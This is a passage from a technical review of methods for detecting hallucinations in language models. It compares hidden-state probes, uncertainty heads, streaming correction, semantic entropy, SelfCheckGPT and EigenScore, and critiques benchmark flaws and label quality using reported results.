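| LoRA probe, strong KL penalty | 0.89 | 53% | 71.2% |

The last version penalizes any difference between the altered model's next-token probabilities and the original's, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It kept nearly all of the gain in detection without the loss of quality, so it is the better choice for a live service. A linear probe avoids that loss altogether.

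A less resource-intensive improvement might be to replace the linear probe with a small neural network. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) does this, on the grounds that a linear probe cannot detect the subtle differences between invented and real entities.

### What an entity probe misses

The main gap is errors in how real entities relate to each other. Some labelled spans cover whole phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the institution exists but the election may not have happened. But most spans are much shorter (the median is five tokens), so the probe has relatively few examples of this kind to learn from.

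Obeso and colleagues also did not train the probes to find faulty reasoning or contradictions with a supplied document. Attention-based methods such as Lookback Lens are designed to detect those contradictions.

### Scoring whole claims

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, score claims instead. Their detector, called an uncertainty head, is a small transformer with about 10 million parameters that runs beside an unchanged language model. (It is unrelated to the attention heads inside the model.) It works in four steps:

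1. For each token, it takes the attention weights on the last few tokens from the model's attention heads, plus the logprobs of the most likely next tokens. Two preceding tokens were enough in the final versions.
2. It compresses these numbers into a shorter vector and adds a marker that shows whether the token belongs to the claim in question.
3. One or two transformer layers combine information from the tokens across the answer.
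4. It averages the results over the claim's tokens and outputs a probability that the claim is unsupported.

To train a head for Mistral 7B, the researchers generated 3,300 biographies, which GPT-4o split into about 58,000 claims. GPT-4o then judged each claim after reasoning about it in writing. This cost about $100, or three cents per biography, far less than web search. But the labels depend on GPT-4o's knowledge, so it could approve a false claim if its knowledge contains the same error.

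The next table compares methods by the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flagged claims that are unsupported as the detector goes from flagging a few claims to flagging them all. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of unsupported claims in the test, so the baseline differs from row to row.

| Topic | Guessing | Claim-conditioned probability | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | Uncertainty head |
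|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (used in training) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The uncertainty head performed best on seven of the eight topics and was narrowly second on landmarks. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and test claims, which may favour the trained detectors.

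Attention was more useful than hidden states in this design. On validation biographies, a head using attention and probabilities scored 0.64. Adding hidden states lowered its score to 0.59, and a head using only hidden states scored 0.58. Shelmanov and colleagues found that heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data.

This is consistent with the success of the entity probes. A linear probe has far fewer parameters to overfit, and 2,000 labelled answers were enough for linear probes on three other models to reach AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact. The two studies used different units, labels and metrics, so their scores cannot be compared to determine which approach is more accurate.

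Shelmanov and colleagues also released uncertainty heads that score individual tokens rather than claims, and *Gaokerena* (2026) adapts the method to a Persian medical model. In the training it describes, tokens outside any claim do not affect the loss, whereas Obeso and colleagues label them as correct.

### The delay from extracting claims

The uncertainty head added 4.9% to the time needed to generate and score answers. That figure excludes the time GPT-4o took to extract claims in the experiments. Shelmanov and colleagues expect that a small specialised model could extract claims with negligible overhead, but they did not measure this.

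Extracting claims delays the scores as well as adding computation. An extractor usually needs a complete sentence, because the last words may change the claim. It then writes out the claims and matches each one to the original tokens. If a sentence contains three claims of ten tokens each and the extractor writes 100 tokens per second, the scores will arrive at least 0.3 seconds after the sentence ends, by which time the user may have read it. A service could hold back each sentence until its scores are ready, but the text would then appear in bursts.

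### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Streaming detection produces a score with each new token, so the application can intervene before the answer is finished. A linear probe suits this well because the forward pass has already computed the hidden state, and the probe adds very little computation.

The simplest way to act on a probe's token scores is to stop the answer when one is too high. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with a LoRA probe, replacing the answer with an abstention as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B answered 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With it, the model answered 19% and got 50% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss too high for practical use.

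An application can also correct an answer while the model is generating it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this with Gemma 3 12B on LongFact++ prompts. One probe finds the boundaries of each entity, and another estimates whether the entity is hallucinated. If the estimate exceeds 0.7, the model keeps, retracts or corrects the entity in a separate context. The system inserts the result into the answer, and the model continues from there.

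Hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. This total has three parts:

- Training the model to make better corrections also made it hallucinate less in the first place, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
- The corrections themselves account for 13 points.
- The largest part, 35 points, came from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. Seeing them seems to have made the model more cautious.

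The full reduction required 32 candidate corrections for each flagged entity, and further probes helped choose the best one. Without extra training, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% using the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for both training and evaluation, and Prasad and colleagues checked some of them by hand.

Detecting hallucinations during streaming was harder than in the initial test. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on entities whose boundaries were given. The live system had to find the boundaries itself and monitor the newly trained model. It caught only 56% of hallucinations, though 85% of its flags were correct. Of the hallucinations it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

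*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that steering a model with the signal its probes had detected did not correct the errors. Steering changes the hidden states directly instead of asking the model for a correction.

### What a detector gains by waiting

A streaming score cannot use words that the model has not yet written, even when those words would change whether a claim is true. For example, after writing "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model could add "according to a common misconception", which would make the sentence true.

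Hallucinated words also tend to come in runs, so the surrounding words help to locate an error. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports that in RAGTruth, a word has a 90% chance of being hallucinated if the previous word was, and a 0.6% chance if it was not. Itkin's detector uses external measures, such as overlap with the source and a small language model's probabilities. A version that scored each word separately had an AUROC of 0.73, while a network that processed the sequence in both directions reached 0.84.

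A streaming detector could still achieve some of that gain, because it can use earlier words. Some of the gain also came from using a more flexible model, since a neural network that scored each word separately reached 0.77. Even the best version had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only about 0.24, because fewer than 6% of the words were hallucinated and false alarms were common.

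If an application can wait until an answer is complete, a separate model can then check the text for errors. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained such detectors to mark errors in mathematical solutions. On wrong solutions from one benchmark, their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached a token-level F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times larger. The detector doesn't need access to the model that wrote the solution, but it requires running an additional model.

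In long reasoning, a detector can revise its judgement after each step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses one probe to judge whether the current sentence introduces an error, and another to judge whether the reasoning so far depends on errors. If a model makes an arithmetic slip and later corrects it, the first probe should flag the slip, and the second probe's score should fall again after the correction.

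In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the sentence-level probe caught only about a third of errors in the first third of the reasoning, but more than 80% in the last third. Early errors are the most useful to catch, since stopping there saves the most work. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may be part of the problem. The probe's AUROC was higher early on (about 0.89, against 0.82 later), so a lower threshold for the first steps should catch more errors, though it would also raise more false alarms.

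## Is it better to sample several answers and compare them?

Most of the detectors described so far work from a single answer. Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. On short factual questions, this often detects errors better than simple scores based on the token probabilities of one answer. But it takes several times as much computation, and it cannot detect errors the model repeats every time.

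### How semantic entropy works

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so a detector has to compare meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over distinct meanings. Farquhar and colleagues refined it in their 2024 *Nature* study, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The refined version has four steps:

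1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Each new answer needs checking against only one member of each existing group.
3. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. It adjusts these probabilities for answer length and then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
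4. It computes the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) ln P(group)

If a service returns no probabilities, a developer can use each group's share of the samples as P(group). Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version works about as well.

Suppose six of ten answers about Australia's capital mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy in natural logarithms). Ten different meanings would give 2.30, the highest possible score for ten samples. Ten answers with the same meaning would give zero, even if they all meant Sydney, which is wrong.

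Grouping can change the score a great deal. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers, but 0.33 once the first two are in one group. (Their 2023 formula averages −ln P equally over the groups instead of weighting it by probability. It would give 1.34 in the Canberra example, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.)

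The grouping step makes some mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues' entailment model was right on 93% of trivia answers and 96% of answers to questions about a passage, in a sample of 300 answers they labelled by hand. Strict entailment can also separate answers that a user would treat as the same. When Llama 2 70B answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* describes a variant, Kernel Language Entropy, that uses degrees of similarity instead of all-or-nothing groups.

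### How well semantic entropy detects errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested Meta's OPT models. For the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups of answers with the same meaning gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into 3.9 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong, and 1.9 when it was right.

The *Nature* study tested six post-trained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five data sets: trivia, Wikipedia questions, biomedical questions, Google searches and simple mathematics. The models wrote one-sentence answers without seeing any source passages. Each data set had 400 test questions, and for each question GPT-4 judged a separate low-temperature answer against the reference answer. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and data set.

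| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Logistic regression on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

The ungrouped entropy also used several samples, so semantic entropy's higher score shows the benefit of grouping answers by meaning, not of sampling. The comparison with logistic regression is less informative because each data set supplied only 400 training questions, far fewer than probes usually get. HALT's probe, which had more training data, usually beat semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues take semantic entropy's lead over the regression as a sign that arbitrary errors are a main category of mistakes, but more training data might have reversed the result.

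Long answers need more preparation before they can be compared, because a resampled sentence may be about a different subject. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of the answers, averaged over the six questions, with the original claim counted as an answer to each. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true. The method needs 18 extra answers per claim, and most of its mistakes came from poorly targeted questions.

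### Comparing the text sentence by sentence

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence of an answer against other sampled answers. It needs only text, so it works with any hosted API. The paper tests five ways of checking, from counting rare words to generating quiz questions. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one sample at a time and judges whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average over all the samples. Another version needs less compute. It uses a small entailment model to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, then averages those probabilities.

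The method was tested on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, with all 1,908 sentences labelled by hand. The method compared each passage with 20 samples. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. The harder test covers only major inaccuracies and leaves out passages that GPT-3 invented entirely.

| Score | Any inaccuracy | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
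| Guessing | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Mean logprob | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The high scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, since 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. Four samples worked nearly as well as 20. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

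SelfCheckGPT scores a particular statement, while semantic entropy measures the spread of answers to a question. In the Canberra example, the semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the user receives. With the same ten samples, SelfCheckGPT would give "Canberra" a score of about 0.4 and "Melbourne" about 0.9.

This difference matters when someone adapts semantic entropy to single claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) classifies each of 25 samples by whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't address a claim, and computes the entropy across those three categories. If all 25 samples contradicted the claim, the entropy would be zero, and a false claim would look safe.

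### Comparing hidden states

Both methods usually need a second model to compare the answers. EigenScore avoids this by comparing the hidden states of the model that wrote them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, take the hidden state of the last token of each answer at a middle layer. From K answers they build a K × K matrix Σ, in which each entry is the covariance between two answers' hidden states. The score is:

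EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) × (log λ₁ + … + log λₖ)

Here λ₁ to λₖ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, and α is 0.001, which keeps the logarithms finite. A higher score means that the answers differ more. Suppose the hidden states of two answers each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The eigenvalues are then about 1.5 and 0.5, and the score is −0.06 using base-10 logarithms, which match the published examples. If the two hidden states are identical, the eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.001, and the score falls to −1.35.

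The table gives AUROC for the first version of LLaMA 7B with ten samples. Lexical similarity measures how much the samples' wording overlaps. Perplexity uses only one answer.

| Test | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, sampling gave no advantage over perplexity. In a separate comparison on CoQA with five samples, EigenScore reached 0.71, SelfCheckGPT 0.69 and semantic entropy 0.65. Chen and colleagues copied the semantic entropy figure from another paper, so it is weak evidence that semantic entropy performs worse than the other two methods.

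Sampling several answers does not always detect hallucinations better than a good score from one answer. In Moslonka and colleagues' tests, a trained score based on the entropy of the top few tokens did better than SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers. The evidence for grouping answers by meaning is therefore stronger than the evidence that a developer must sample at all.

The number and variety of samples also matter. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 15 samples and then levelled off. They also found that it fell sharply at temperatures above 1. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, because a low temperature produces too little variety and a high one produces more wrong answers.

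All these methods assume that the model itself produced the answer being tested. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, instead used right and wrong answers supplied by benchmarks. EigenScore and a simple agreement score had an AUROC of at most 0.54. Both used samples generated from the question alone, so their scores could not reflect which supplied answer was being tested. Aiersilan rightly attributes the result to this test design. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, also report scores near chance for several sampling methods, in a broader study of how benchmarks affect detectors.

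### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Sampling five to ten answers to each question takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. They sample ten answers to each training question, compute the discrete semantic entropy, and label it high or low, so nobody has to check whether any answer is right. They choose the cutoff that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible. They then train a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state of a separate, greedily decoded answer.

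Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples. It can use a hidden state from near the end of the answer, or one from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Across models and data sets, the AUROC for telling high from low semantic entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95 with the hidden state from the answer, and slightly lower with the one from the question. Some of the highest scores came from biomedical questions, where a probe could do well just by detecting yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings.

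Another experiment suggests that the probe detects more than the type of question. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to trivia questions, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

Sampling ten answers detected errors better than either semantic entropy probes or ordinary probes trained on correctness labels. On data sets used in training, the average difference in AUROC between the two kinds of probe was less than 0.03 for every model. On new data sets, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.077 for Llama 2 7B. For models with 70 billion parameters, their lead was between 0.022 and 0.079.

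Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. Ordinary probes may also learn clues that work on only one data set, such as which subjects the model tends to get wrong.

The probe also learns semantic entropy's mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the training label is "low entropy". *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a two-input logistic regression to combine semantic entropy, or a probe that predicts it, with a probe trained on correctness.

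### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT depend only on what the model is likely to write, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* points out, but whether an answer is true also depends on the world. Suppose a model trained in 2025 always answers that 20 EU countries use the euro. This was correct until Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. The model's semantic entropy is zero both before and after that date because its answers don't change. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would not reveal the error.

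Sampled answers can also disagree when all of them are correct. A model asked ten times to name a Nobel laureate in physics could give ten different correct answers, which would have the highest possible semantic entropy.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured repeated errors. It called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. The table gives AUROC ranges for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions.

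| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, same data set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, new data set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the sampled answers don't vary in meaning. It can score below 0.5 because some correct answers vary. The drop for the other detectors is more informative. Probes had the highest average scores on self-consistent errors, but Tan and colleagues trained them specifically on such errors, whereas an ordinary probe would be trained on a mix of error types.

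EigenScore also misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA 7B which team had won the most Stanley Cups, every sample named the Detroit Red Wings instead of the Montreal Canadiens. The score was −2.63, the same as for another question that the model answered correctly in every sample. Chen and colleagues tried to make such errors less consistent by cutting off extreme values in the hidden states during generation, but this raised EigenScore's AUROC by only about 0.01.

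Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models got larger, while self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern continues, comparing samples will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

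A different model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined that probe's score with the score from a probe on the original model. With Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, this raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88. The Llama probe alone scored 0.87, so most of the gain came from checking the answer with a stronger model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the combined score to 0.85, even though its probe alone was slightly worse than the original model's.

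## Do the detectors work outside the tests they were built on?

Researchers usually test a detector on the same kind of questions they used to train or tune it. An application's users ask other kinds of questions, and the model's errors may also differ. Several studies have measured how much accuracy detectors lose under new conditions, and most found large losses. However, the largest study has flaws that limit what it can show about real use.

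### 22 detectors on six data sets

In May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six data sets. They ran all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on eleven other open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They suspected that many published scores came from flaws in the data sets and had little to do with signs of error inside the model.

They mainly object to teacher-forced data sets, in which researchers supply an answer and the model only reads it. They argue that in four of the six data sets, the prompt contains both a right and a wrong answer, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in wording, regardless of what the model knows. They contrast these with HaluBench and RAGTruth, whose answers they describe as freely generated and labelled afterwards.

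One baseline tests how well wrong answers can be detected from wording alone, without access to the model. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and measures the cosine similarity between the wrong answer and the reference answer. On HaluEval, a set of general-knowledge questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.98.

PARALLAX also introduced its own probe, called DRIFT. HALT's paper now has that title too, so "the PARALLAX probe" is clearer. The probe averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each of four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. For each of the six pairs of layers, it computes the difference between the two averages, the length of that difference, and the cosine similarity between the averages. A logistic regression combines these values, which total 49,164 for Llama 3.3 70B.

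The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is a probe on the last token's hidden state. "Activation variance" samples ten answers, measures how much each number in the hidden state varies across the answers, and trains a logistic regression on the variances.

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu (medicine) | Legal cases | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
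| PARALLAX probe | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean logprob | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

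When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the HaluEval test with freely generated answers, the PARALLAX probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They conclude that the answer text in the prompt accounted for most of the original score.

The PARALLAX probe and SAPLMA both reached 0.91 on HaluBench and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. On TruthfulQA, they averaged only 0.67 and 0.71, respectively. Comparing layers seems to add little, because a version that joined the hidden states end to end did as well on HaluBench and better on TruthfulQA (0.72). The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and calls it an unsolved benchmark for detectors of this kind.

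### Results that contradict each other

The paper's results table contradicts that last claim. It lists activation variance at 0.78 on RAGTruth, far above the stated maximum, and another probe at 0.39, below the stated minimum. If 0.78 is correct, at least one method that reads hidden states works fairly well on RAGTruth.

There is some reason to doubt the 0.78, because the same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, much worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the low score to models repeating popular myths with little variation, which reverses the usual signal. That reversal is plausible, but a classifier trained on labelled myths should have learned it. A mistake in the experiment could have affected both results.

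The paper also gives two values for the word-overlap baseline on HaluBench, 0.77 in the results table and about 0.50 in a diagram. It uses the lower value as evidence that HaluBench is free of wording clues. If the baseline is 0.77, HaluBench has stronger wording clues than MedHallu or TruthfulQA, which the paper treats as contaminated. The higher value is probably correct, since the paper uses it when checking the PARALLAX probe's lead over the baseline. With that value, the lead is 0.14 rather than 0.41.

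The baseline is hard to interpret. As written, the formula gives one similarity score to each pair of answers, so it cannot rank the wrong answer above the right one. The researchers may have compared every answer with the reference instead. The right answers would then match it almost perfectly, and a high baseline score would mean that right and wrong answers use different words. A detector without the reference might not be able to use that difference. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so the wording didn't help every probe.

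The RAGTruth test is also small. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers and say they held out a fifth for testing. On 100 answers, a detector with no signal could score from about 0.38 to 0.62 by chance, so the test could easily miss a weak but real signal.

### The tested models did not write the answers

A bigger problem is that other models, or people, wrote the labelled answers in RAGTruth and HaluBench, as the papers that introduced these data sets show. Hussain and Kantarcioglu nevertheless treat both data sets as tests of free generation.

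To build *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 inputs to six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Two people independently labelled each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on where it was. None of the six models is among the twelve in the PARALLAX study. Because the labels apply to these older models' answers, Llama 3.3 70B must have read those answers rather than generated its own.

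HaluBench contains even less free generation. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled about 15,000 examples from six data sets, each example with a question, a source passage and an answer. For four of the data sets, the right answers were already there, and GPT-4o made the wrong ones by slightly altering right answers. Another 900 examples came from RAGTruth, and the remaining 10,000 came from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu give no weight because of its wording. A random sample of 500 HaluBench examples would contain about 335 from HaluEval.

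*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write the false answers, with instructions that each be at most about five words longer than the right one. Five words is still a large difference when the right answer is a single word, such as "Conservative", so a probe might learn to recognise length or ChatGPT's style. The original HaluEval test showed the model one answer at a time, chosen at random from the right and wrong ones. Later researchers chose to put both answers in the prompt, which the data set does not require.

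A score of 0.91 on HaluBench shows that a probe can recognise many false answers as Llama reads them, but another model wrote most of those answers to be false. The probe might not detect Llama's own mistakes, since artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, as Niu and colleagues warn.

The low RAGTruth scores are equally limited. If Llama 2 was unsure of a name it invented, its token probabilities may have reflected that, but they weren't available to Llama 3.3 70B. EigenScore is particularly disadvantaged, as in Aiersilan's test, because it doesn't use the supplied answer. SelfCheckGPT does compare its samples with that answer, so its scores of 0.54 are harder to explain this way.

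Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes usually lost little accuracy when reading another model's text. RAGTruth is a hard data set, but other detectors have scored above 0.57 on it when they read the internals of the model that wrote the answers. ReDeEP, which combines attention with signs of stored knowledge, scored 0.75 to 0.82. One of its three models, Llama 3 8B, was not among RAGTruth's original six, and *LUMINA* (2025) notes that ReDeEP's developers collected and labelled new answers from it. TOHA, the attention-graph method, scored 0.65 on one of RAGTruth's tasks with Llama 2 7B.

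The repeated HaluEval test is more informative because the answers were freely generated. But the drop from 0.96 to 0.62 has at least two possible causes. The prompt no longer contained the answers, and the errors were no longer ones that ChatGPT had been asked to write. Whatever the cause, the probe's original score was a poor guide to how well it would work on freely generated answers.

### Wrong labels and long answers

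A test can also mislead when its labels are wrong. Many studies mark an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined a common measure of this kind, ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts:

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and R is the sequence's length divided by the reference's. The study followed earlier work in counting answers that scored below 0.3 as hallucinations. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital city of Australia is Canberra". Then P is 1/7, R is 1 and the score is 0.25, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. The one-word answer "Canberra" would score 1.

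Three people judged 200 answers from Mistral 7B. The sample included extra cases where ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. The human judges agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judge model's. Both rates would be higher on an ordinary sample, which would contain fewer disputed answers.

The table shows how the choice of labels changed the AUROC of three detectors, averaged over three sets of questions.

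| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore looked like the best of the three on both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy was the best with the judge's labels. The largest change in the study was in perplexity's AUROC, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on Google search questions. That is a 31% drop. The paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score instead of the starting one. Perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed for Llama, so faulty labels do not inflate every result.

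Much of the inflation seems to come from length. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores even when they are right, so a detector that gives long answers high uncertainty scores will appear to find errors. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In a separate experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times raised AUROC on the search questions from 0.852 to 0.964, even though the repetition added no information.

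Answer length also carries some information about correctness, because wrong answers tended to be longer even under the judge's labels. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which requires the extra work of comparing the answers' meanings, did only slightly better, at 0.77 and 0.73. This suggests that any new detector should have to beat answer length.

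The judge's labels are also imperfect, and the study counts refusals as hallucinations. The *Nature* study of semantic entropy used GPT-4 to label its short answers, so faulty ROUGE-L labels cannot explain its main result.

### Moving a probe to a new data set

Even with good labels, a probe trained on one task often fails on another. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred poorly across tasks, except where the tasks needed similar skills. If hidden states contained a single signal for truth, a probe that found it in trivia answers should also work on answers to questions about arithmetic or pronouns. The poor transfer suggests that the probes learned several signals, or clues specific to each data set.

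Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested the PARALLAX probe on every pairing of their six data sets. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on new HaluBench examples, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, much worse than guessing. An application's developers would need their own labels to discover that the scores were reversed and correct for it.

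The probe transferred best from HaluEval to HaluBench, scoring about 0.73. This is weak evidence that it generalizes, since most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. The exact figures are also uncertain because the transfer test and the main results disagree. When trained and tested on HaluBench, the probe scores 0.80 in the transfer test but 0.91 in the main results. On TruthfulQA, the scores are 0.60 and 0.73.

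Tan and colleagues' probes for self-consistent errors lost much less performance on a new data set. But both data sets contained short factual questions, so the change was easier than moving from trivia to summaries.

### What transfers may be consistency, not accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) show more specifically what carries over to new tests. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering, through a linear probe and LoRA changes to its layers. The training target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option.

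Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. Part of that gain may come from measuring confidence differently, because the untrained models stated a number in words, while the trained models' confidence came from a probe.

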